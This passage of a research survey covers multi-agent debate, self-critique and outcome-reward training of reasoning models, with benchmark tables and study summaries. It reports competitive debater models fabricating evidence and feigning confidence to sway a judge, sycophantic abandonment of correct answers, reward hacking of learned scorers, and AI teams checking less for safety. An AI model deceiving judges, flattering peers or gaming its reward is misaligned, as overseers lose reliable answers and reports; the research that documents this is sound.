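Voting, by contrast, can find the right answer even if each agent gives it less than half the time, as long as it is the most likely answer and the vote is large enough. The formal guarantee requires more than K/Δ² voters, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the next most likely. With four options and a ten-percentage-point lead, that means more than 400 voters, so Choi and colleagues analyze small groups separately.

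The measured accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts. But that model assumes that agents only count answers. If an agent instead reads an argument, finds the flaw and discounts the answer, its expected belief in the right answer can rise. The theorem applies to debate in which no agent evaluates the arguments, and it doesn't show whether a particular group of AI models evaluates them.

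Choi and colleagues also estimated how much better debate could be. In one version, they used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers. A five-round debate among Qwen agents then averaged 82.9%, six points above the plain vote. Since the answer key isn't available in practice, they also tried having agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, just short of the plain vote.

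### How debates lose right answers

Average accuracy can stay flat even when many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked these changes in three-model teams drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They tested all ten possible teams on CommonSenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Each test used 100 questions, repeated with five random seeds. Each debate had two rounds, and they compared the team's majority answer before and after the debate.

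Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including for every team on CommonSenseQA. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistrals went from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the other changes are about as large as their standard errors, so the consistent drop on CommonSenseQA is better evidence than most of the individual figures.

Across the debates, agents moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not noticeably reduce how often the agents gave up right answers, and in many cases they did so more often. Telling a model about payoffs only weakly imitates the incentives that Mercier describes, since the model neither gains nor loses anything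 by its answer.

The nine improvements include some mixed teams. Debate raised the scores of a team with one copy of each model from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2%. The only mixed team to beat its best member had two GPT-4o-minis and a Llama. It scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a lead of 1.4 points that is within the margin of error. Anyone who knew which model was strongest would have done about as well by asking only that model.

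These results don't show whether the arguments themselves caused the damage. A debating agent also gets a longer prompt and a second attempt, either of which could change its answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects by running teams of ten identical agents for three rounds under different conditions. In the debate condition, each agent read shortened reasoning from all nine peers. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote. The questions came from five difficult MMLU subjects and from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with large, unusual ones.

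| Model | Benchmark | Single answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU subset | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU subset | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
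| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU subset | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate did worse than self-correction in every row, although the differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Reasoning about other problems helped Qwen more than reasoning about the problem at hand.

Self-correction looks much better in this study than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Voting can't be the whole reason, because before any revision, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the correct answer on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard problems. A likelier explanation is that revision let the agents write out more of their working, which the first prompt had limited to four lines. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single Qwen agent more space and told it to check its work, it scored 66.7% on the MMLU questions, the same as ten self-correcting agents, using a tenth of the tokens. The study is therefore stronger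 evidence for longer working than for self-criticism.

Debate's most striking failure was with Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time. In 56 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, a majority of agents had started with the right answer. Qwen's agents fixed wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, but the team still did worse with debate than with self-correction because its agents had become too similar. At least one Qwen agent had the right answer on 70.3% of problems after self-correction but on only 64.5% after debate, so there were fewer problems on which a vote could select the right answer.

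Debate also used far more tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 18,240 per problem in debate and 5,396 in self-correction. Almost all of the extra tokens were text the agents read, since they wrote about the same amount in both. When each agent read the responses of two peers rather than nine, the total fell to 8,251 tokens and accuracy stayed about the same, at 59.7%.

Some apparent failures had a technical cause. With a limit of 350 tokens per response, Ministral debaters often ran out of space before answering the MMLU questions, and by the third round 82% of their responses were unusable. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced debate's deficit from 26.3 points to 3.3.

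These agents were ordinary chat models, and reasoning models might handle debate better. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a small test with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, using 100 questions from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Single answer | Vote of ten | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| MMLU subset | 85.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

On the MMLU questions, debate got four more right than the vote, but it used 21,472 tokens per question compared with 1,473 for a single answer. The agents changed their answers in only 2% to 6% of cases per round, and on these questions they corrected errors more often than they introduced them. Bertalanič and Fortuna still describe the model as highly sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree, because over 93% of agents gave the answer most common among their peers. That figure includes agents that had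 agreed from the start, and because so few answers changed, it mostly reflects answers that already matched.

### Disagreement on instruction

Newer models may have the opposite problem. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. Some groups used a single model, some used three versions of GPT-5.6, and some mixed GPT-5.6 with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, Qian prompted the model to seek common ground, stay neutral or stress-test the other's position.

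The instruction largely determined how much the models said they agreed. Under the friendly instruction, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under the hostile one. An outside model that read only the arguments mostly confirmed these reports, so the hostile replies did contain real disagreement. Yet in two-member debates the models switched answers in only 4% to 5% of turns, and their final choice matched their first in at least 92% of comparisons.

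Qian also measured the probability that the two open-weight models, Qwen and Inkling, gave to each answer. A peer's objection barely changed the probability of the option a model had already chosen. When Qian separately asked Qwen how far it agreed with its own earlier statement, its most likely rating dropped from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases. Criticism had weakened Qwen's support for its reasoning without changing its conclusion.

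Opinion questions have no correct answer, so keeping the same position is not an error, and Qian did not measure accuracy. The result does bear on Mercier's condition that participants in a useful argument really disagree. A model prompted to write objections may have no view of its own, and the model that reads them may have no reason to give them weight.

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) took 127 questions on which three samples from Llama-3.1-8B had all agreed and asked the model to criticize its answer and decide whether to change it. It changed all 127 answers, although about half had been right. The prompt required a reason why the answer might be wrong, so the model may have been following the format. Either way, its objections did not help identify which answers were wrong.

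### Errors that a vote cannot fix

Critique could help most on questions where a vote fails because most samples agree on the same wrong answer. Hu and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing three methods, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question: a single answer, a vote among three answers, and a debate in which two agents criticized each other and a moderator decided. The questions came from GSM8K and from MuSiQue, where an answer requires combining several facts.

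| Model | Benchmark | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate beat the vote only with Llama on MuSiQue, where it used several times as many tokens because the two methods had the same token limit but the votes were short. Debate led by 3.4 points, getting 47 questions right that the vote got wrong and missing 37 that the vote got right. A perfect rule for choosing between the two methods for each question would have scored 56.0%.

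Nobody has such a rule. The obvious candidate, debating only when the votes disagree, helps a little. When all three votes differed, debate fixed 16 answers and spoiled 2. When all three agreed, it fixed 17 and spoiled 18. Hu and colleagues write in their summary that the votes were unanimous in 66% of the cases where debate helped, but their counts give 36%. The 66% also includes questions on which two of the three votes agreed. Even by the lower figure, debating only when the votes disagree would miss more than a third of the cases where debate helped.

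### Different models and honest evidence

Identical copies of a model tend to miss the same mistakes, so it makes sense to use a different model as the critic. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, measured how much this could help on a benchmark where models look for mistakes in other models' responses. If two models each misjudge 30 responses out of 100, but only 15 of those are misjudged by both, a perfect referee choosing between their judgments would make 15 errors, half as many as either model. Across the pairs they tested, a perfect referee would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors. The reductions were larger when the two models came from different companies.

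Getting those savings depends on how the models talk. Chen and colleagues compared debates in which two models argued for assigned opposite answers, debates in which they sought agreement, and a collaborative format of their own. They scored each by F2, a measure that combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake) and recall R (the share of mistakes that get flagged):

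F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

Recall counts for more. A precision of 0.8 with a recall of 0.5 gives 0.54, while the reverse gives 0.71.

Competitive debaters fabricated evidence and used an overconfident tone to win over the judge. On four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored between 14 and 45 points below the better model alone. Debaters who sought agreement echoed each other, and the stronger one often gave up a correct judgment. Their score was about the average of the two models' scores. Only the collaborative format beat the better model on average, and it also beat repeated sampling and voting on the same token budget. However, a higher F2 score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is better at telling correct responses from mistaken ones, because F2 favors judges that flag more readily. If half of all responses contain mistakes, a judge that flags everything scores 0.83.

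Chen and colleagues account for the pattern with a judge who adds up evidence. The judge starts with log-odds Λ₀ that there is a mistake, and the two debaters' messages contribute l_A and l_B:

Λ = Λ₀ + l_A + l_B.

A message that is three times as likely when there is a mistake as when there isn't raises an undecided judge's estimate of the chance of a mistake from 50% to 75%. A message that is equally likely either way doesn't change the estimate. If debaters want only to win, they may make the same persuasive arguments whatever the truth is, and a sensible judge then learns nothing from them. Chen and colleagues prove that this outcome is always possible under competition, not that it always happens. They acknowledge experiments in which competitive debate did inform the judge. Their argument for collaboration assumes that debaters aim to be informative, and instructing them to do so in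 a prompt doesn't ensure that they will.

The format also includes a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's aims. Debaters must support claims with quotations, and a program checks that the quoted words appear in the source. This makes invented quotations easy to catch, much as the digit game in *AI safety via debate* stopped players from altering a pixel.

Mixed teams without such a protocol give uneven results. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined five Llama agents with five Ministral agents, and on GSM-Hard their debate reached 62.0%, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% when the models debated copies of themselves. On MMLU, the same mixed team scored 48.0%, between the 45.0% of an all-Llama team and the 62.0% of an all-Ministral one. Qwen and Llama together did worse than Qwen on both benchmarks. These results come from single runs on 100 questions. Such unevenness would be expected under Mercier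 and Sperber's theory, which Pecher's 2026 master's dissertation tests on debating models, because different opinions help only if the participants can tell a good argument from a bad one.

### A separate role for checking

The clearest success for prompted critique comes from mathematical proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used a model as both solver and verifier on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solver wrote a proof and tried to improve it. The verifier then checked the proof step by step and listed faults without repairing them, separating errors from steps that lacked justification. The solver revised the proof using this list. The pipeline accepted a proof only after it had passed the check five times in a row, and abandoned an attempt if serious faults persisted through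 ten rounds.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in both roles, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. When the same models each produced 32 solutions and submitted the one that looked best, they earned 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points, respectively. Choosing from 32 attempts is a strong baseline, but the comparison doesn't control for the amount of text generated, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

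The critic here was the same model as the generator, an arrangement that failed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. The newer models were much stronger, but the task was also different. A critic can point to the line where a proof has a gap, while the answer to a word problem or an everyday question often gives it less to check. Voting is also a poor alternative for proofs, because two correct proofs seldom match and there may be no short final answer to count.

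Repeated checking helps when the critic misses a flaw on some readings but not on all of them. If it passes a flawed proof 40% of the time and its checks are independent, the proof survives five checks only 1% of the time. A sound proof that passes each check 95% of the time survives all five 77% of the time. If the critic misses the same flaw on every reading, five checks are no better than one.

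The pipeline also makes one role responsible for finding faults, whereas in an ordinary debate every agent is both author and reviewer. Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and when they met a problem they more often ignored it or passed it on. Group chats and mutual critique didn't reliably fix this, but appointing one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. The study measured safe conduct rather than correct answers, but an unchecked error can spread through a team in the same way.

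## Whether models trained alone learn to criticise themselves (2025 and 2026)

Most of the models in these debate experiments had no special training in finding their own mistakes. A model trained alone, without a critic, might still learn to find them. Suppose it makes a mistake, corrects it partway through and reaches the right answer. Rewarding the final answer then makes the whole chain of thought more probable, including the correction. A chain that leaves the same mistake uncorrected ends in a wrong answer and becomes less probable. The model should therefore learn to check its reasoning if checking often leads to a right answer it would otherwise have missed.

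### DeepSeek's experiment

DeepSeek tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and rewarded it for correct answers and correct format without giving it worked solutions to imitate. In 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

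The model's chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over the problem from the start. The researchers counted uses of ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that the total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

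These counts are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. The list includes "but" and "however", which don't always signal self-criticism, and a longer chain can contain more of any word. The jump in "wait" also happened near step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum response length and both accuracy and length rose sharply.

The accuracy figures are the best evidence that a model can do without an outside critic. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, scored 9.3% on the same AIME, and a vote over 64 samples raised its score only to 13.4%. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with a single chain. On a wider set of competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers barely helped, even though together they contain more text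 than one DeepSeek-R1 chain.

DeepSeek's researchers explain that independent samples can't build on one another, whereas a model working through one long chain can backtrack. But the two models differ in much more than backtracking, so the comparison shows how well the whole training method works, but not how much of the gain came from self-criticism.

### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning, and gave three reasons for abandoning it. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, DeepSeek considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power.

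DeepSeek's researchers saw a similar problem when they trained a model against a learned helpfulness score. The score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, so for the final DeepSeek-R1 they used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

The researchers found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and they did not conclude from their own failure that the approach can't work. Their objections apply most strongly to a scorer that stays fixed while the generator learns to exploit it. A critic that keeps learning might be harder to exploit.

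"Trained alone" is also only partly accurate for DeepSeek-V3-Base. The web pages it was trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it may have picked up reasoning habits from them. To check whether the method depended on such examples, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Training alone therefore works without such examples, but smaller models gain more from imitating a stronger model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% when trained alone and 72.6% when trained to imitate chains written by DeepSeek-R1.

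### Where the rechecking comes from

Training a model alone may strengthen a habit of self-criticism that it already has. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote "wait", "aha" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected like this more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it. That comparison alone can't show whether reflection helps, because a model may reflect most when an attempt is going badly.

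Training doesn't always make rechecking more common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained on a single problem wrote "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often late in training. When the same researchers trained a model on about 1,200 problems, these words became slightly rarer and the responses shorter.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked how often many open models used the word "wait" across their training. In 18 reinforcement learning runs on models that had hardly ever used the word, accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark (MATH-500) rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of those runs "wait" stayed below one use per 20,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in 2.4 million tokens, though part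 of its improvement reflects a prompt format that suited the untrained model badly. Other phrases, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

Most models that do use the word "wait" learned it from text. OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of its training, began to write it often after a stage that included examples of reasoning, before any reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to write "wait" by training it on 512 examples. Reinforcement learning then removed the word completely, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

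These results show that training a model alone can greatly improve its accuracy without producing the usual signs of self-criticism. Self-criticism may still be useful, because a model can check a step without writing that it is doing so.

### A test with planted errors

Kou and colleagues also tested whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to real mistakes. They gave it the beginning of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

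| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

To separate sensitivity from a general tendency to raise the alarm, they used a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero would mean that "wait" is equally likely with and without an error. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the model had become better at telling mistakes from sound steps. This is good evidence that a final-answer reward can sharpen a critic inside the model, at least when the model already has the habit of checking.

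Training made the model miss fewer mistakes but also raise more false alarms. If one passage in ten contains an error, the share of alarms (the model saying "wait") that follow a real error rises only from 21% before training to 24% after. The test used planted arithmetic errors, which are easier to find than a wrong assumption, and it did not measure whether the model went on to correct them.

### Conversation within a chain of thought

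In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) drew on Mercier and Sperber's theory to argue that reasoning models improve by simulating a debate-like exchange between different perspectives within a single chain of thought.

Kim and colleagues collected chains of thought on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behavior in each chain. They then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of chains showing each behavior.

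| Behavior | Example | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | "What if...? Then..." | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | "Another idea..." | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | none listed | 29.3 |
| Reconciling perspectives | "So perhaps both are true if..." | 19.1 | 34.4 |

These comparisons are between answers to the same problem and control for chain length, so longer chains don't explain the differences. Conflict is the behavior closest to adversarial critique, and the paper lists no significant increase in it for DeepSeek-R1. But the share of chains expressing negative reactions, such as disagreement or uncertainty, was 16.2 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its chat counterpart.

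On a chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own comparison with another molecule: "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." The chat model DeepSeek-V3 questioned none of its steps on the same problem and gave a wrong answer as "a reasonable estimate".

DeepSeek-R1 showed most of these behaviors more often on harder problems. Kim and colleagues estimate that such behaviors, together with social roles such as agreeing and asking for opinions, account for more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. This estimate comes from correlations, so it could also reflect another skill that makes a model both more accurate and more conversational.

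The results also depend on a model's labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini's counts agreed with a human rater's at 0.86 for conflict but only 0.63 for questions. In Kou and colleagues' study, experts disagreed with one of the two model judges about whether self-revision rose or fell over training. In a sample of 60 sentences, the judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the experts' showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. Kim and colleagues' differences between models are large, and a second labelling model broadly agreed with the first, so mislabelling probably doesn't explain all of them, but smaller changes during a training run are less certain.

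The claim that several "voices" take part is harder to test. Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates and asked Gemini to separate the speakers. In debates with two speakers, it assigned 82% of the text correctly. But every debate had at least two participants, so the test doesn't show how many voices Gemini would find in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

### Changing the conversation to see what happens

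Two experiments went beyond correlation. Both used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

For the first experiment, Kim and colleagues looked inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature was active on expressions of surprise or realization such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. As the model wrote each token, they strengthened this feature by changing its internal activity h to

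h′ = h + s·d,

where d is the direction that corresponds to the feature and s is the strength of the change. At a strength of 10, accuracy on 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. At −10 it fell to 23.8%.

All four conversational behaviors became more common at the positive setting. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped, about four percentage points more than random features of other kinds. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance to the network would have had the same effect.

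This result still doesn't prove that conversation caused the improvement. Strengthening the feature also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per problem. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for roughly a fifth of the gain, but that estimate depends on whether the labelling model counted them correctly. Because the feature represents surprise, strengthening it might help simply by stopping the model from accepting an answer too soon.

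The second experiment trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with rewards for accuracy and format alone. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 steps. The model's chains of thought began to include questions to itself and rejections of its own attempts, although neither earned a reward. At step 40 they mostly listed combinations mechanically. By step 120 they included remarks such as "Again no luck" and suggestions for other approaches. They reconciled different ideas hardly more often than before, so the simulated perspectives mostly competed.

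Kim and colleagues then tested whether examples of dialogue would speed up this learning. A larger Qwen model solved 600 problems both as monologues and as dialogues, in which two to four characters with different personalities questioned and corrected one another until they agreed. The small models imitated either 500 dialogues or 500 monologues before starting reinforcement learning.

| Model and training step | No examples | Monologues | Dialogues |
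|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | about 6% | about 28% | about 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | not given | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | not given | about 18% | 40% |

The two fine-tuned versions of Qwen finished with almost the same performance, so training on dialogues made that model learn faster but not much better. The Llama version trained on dialogues kept a large lead. With only two models, both small, it is hard to know which result is more typical.

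The examples also differed in more than the number of voices. In the paper's illustrations, the dialogue includes a failed attempt and a decision to recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it. The models may have learned from seeing mistakes corrected, which a single voice could demonstrate. A third set of examples, in which one voice makes and corrects mistakes, would help separate the effect of multiple voices from the effect of seeing corrections.

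Models trained on the Countdown dialogues also learned faster than a model without that training when Kim and colleagues retrained them to recognize false political claims. The benefit isn't confined to arithmetic. But this test didn't include a model trained on monologues, so it can't show that the dialogue format was responsible.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical about self-criticism in *First Try Matters*. They examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every possible final answer in each chain, and human checkers accepted 94% of these marks in a sample. Kang and colleagues called everything after the first marked answer "reflection" and checked whether it changed the result.

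More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on difficult ones.

The share of confirmations makes reflection look worse than it is, because confirming a right answer is correct. If a model's first answer is right on 80 questions out of 100 and its final answer is right on 83, reflection has fixed a net three of the 20 mistakes, or 15%. All eight models became more accurate, whereas the chat models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 became less accurate when they reviewed their answers unaided. The tasks and procedures differ, but this suggests that reasoning models review their own work better than the earlier chat models did.

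Leaving out reflection would not save enough tokens for a majority vote, which needs at least three attempts. Even for the model that reflected most, it would save fewer tokens than a second attempt uses. Kang and colleagues instead proposed stopping early when more reflection seemed unlikely to help. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy by no more than 2.9%.

They also tested how reflection in training examples affects a model trained on them. They took correct chains that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each training set contained 28 million tokens. Models trained on chains with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

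Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer examples show several routes to the same solution, which makes the student better at getting the first answer right. But the design gave the students little chance to learn to correct themselves. Even the chains cut at the first answer had to be correct, so the students can have seen few examples of a wrong first answer being fixed.

### Do the findings conflict?

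Much of the apparent conflict arises because Kang and colleagues looked at what a model does after it reaches its first answer, while Kim and colleagues looked at the whole chain. DeepSeek-R1 objected to its comparison with benzene while it was still working towards a solution, so Kang and colleagues' method would normally count that objection as part of reaching the first answer. Self-criticism could therefore improve first answers even if checking finished ones adds little.

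Countdown also makes self-criticism unusually easy. Four numbers can be ordered, combined and bracketed in 7,680 ways, many of them equivalent, but checking one takes only three calculations and a comparison with the target given in the question. A result of 30 when the target is 32 means the model has to keep searching. Most competition problems don't include the correct result, so there may be no sign that a plausible answer is wrong. The doubling of accuracy on Countdown is therefore poor evidence of how much self-criticism would help where answers are hard to check.

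Kim and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the runs in which Kou and colleagues saw accuracy rise without "wait" or similar phrases. Many of those runs started from Qwen2.5 models, the same family as one of the small models that became more conversational on Countdown. The task may explain the difference. Trying combinations and discarding them helps on Countdown, whereas a direct derivation can solve many MATH-500 problems. If so, models learn visible self-criticism when it helps with the task, but can reason well without it.

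Other research leaves it unclear what role these words play. Kou and colleagues cite one study in which suppressing them barely reduced trained models' accuracy, and another in which changes of direction in the text tended to coincide with changes in what the model internally treated as the answer. Some instances of "wait" may therefore mark a real change in the model's internal answer, while others are only a habit of style.

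### What a simulated opponent can supply

A simulated critic runs on the same weights as the generator, but it can still find slips, which are mistakes a model makes when it fails to use knowledge it has. It can repeat a calculation, try another method or notice a condition in the question that the first attempt ignored. In the counterfeit coin problem, any model that can add would find that the first weighing can't balance if something prompted it to compare the pans.

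A simulated critic is less help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the model has a false belief about a chemical reaction, the critic will probably share it, even if it disagrees with the generator about everything else. Identical copies of a model in a debate have the same problem. Giving the critic a different personality doesn't help unless it also makes the model use different knowledge or methods. Shao and colleagues' proof generator tended to pass its own flawed proofs, which shows that this problem occurs in practice.

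A simulated critic also has to continue from the text it is criticising. Participants in a study by Trouche and colleagues judged their own arguments more severely when they believed someone else had written them, but a model that objects to its own reasoning does so partway through its own solution. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that long chains sometimes get stuck on a wrong line of reasoning. Starting the solution again can help, even with the same model.

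DeepSeek-R1's scores on the 2024 AIME give a rough idea of how much rechecking within a chain misses. The researchers generated 64 chains for each of the 30 problems. A single chain was right 79.8% of the time on average, including any corrections the model made along the way. A majority vote was right on 26 problems, or 86.7%, so separate attempts fixed some mistakes that rechecking had missed. On one further problem, the vote was wrong but at least one chain was right, so a critic could have helped if it recognized a good minority argument. On the last three problems, none of the 64 chains reached the right answer, and a critic would have needed an idea that the model had not produced.

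## Which incentives to evaluate are missing when only the final answer is rewarded

Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model some self-criticism, but people who argue are also careful because they could be misled, lose credibility or fail to convince a sceptic. They can also benefit from admitting doubt, since a speaker who claims too much may not be trusted next time.

During training, the nearest thing a model has to an incentive is whatever changes its reward, because it has no reputation or beliefs to protect. The table's middle column follows from how the reward works. The last column shows which effects researchers have measured and which are only inferred.

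| Incentive in human argument | Counterpart in solitary training | Effect on trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a bad argument is costly | Partial: accepting a faulty step costs reward if it makes the answer wrong, but nobody else's arguments are involved | Measured for the model's own steps; inferred for other people's arguments |
| Offering a bad argument is costly | None if the answer is right | Inferred: correct solutions often contain flawed steps, but training may not be the cause |
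| A sceptic must be convinced | None: the program reads only the answer | Measured in small models: reasoning became harder to check on many tasks |
| Admitting doubt can pay | None: "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer | Measured: models decline unanswerable questions less often |

### Whether an answer key can replace a second side

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) argues that a model can't supply the missing incentives to evaluate by itself. Drawing on Mercier and Sperber, it describes evaluation as a division of labor in which "one side proposes a claim, and another side tests it". Language models are trained to produce likely text, and when a model checks its own answer or votes among several, the new text comes from nearly the same probabilities as the old. Agreement may therefore show only that the model is likely to produce that answer. To refute a claim, someone has to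 hold a contrary position and argue for it. An outcome reward, which is one number for a whole attempt, doesn't provide that opposition.

Chang and Chang offer no experiment to support this argument. Copies of a model tend to share mistakes, which supports their premise, but OLMo-3 became much better at noticing planted arithmetic errors during reinforcement learning without an opponent. To get past familiar answers, they suggest assigning models adversarial roles, which changes the probabilities by changing the prompt. A model can also change them within a long chain of thought, by abandoning one approach and starting another. The disagreement is therefore partly about how different a second side has to be from the first.

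The main counterargument is that a reliable answer key already penalizes bad reasoning indirectly. In Ye and colleagues' formula for the expected reward, valid reasoning has an advantage of 1 − ε over invalid reasoning, where ε is the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If invalid reasoning amounts to a guess among 1,000 equally likely numbers, the advantage is 0.999. For a yes-or-no question it is 0.5, and if the model can produce the answer without working it out, it is close to zero. Unlike a critic, an answer key also cannot be persuaded.

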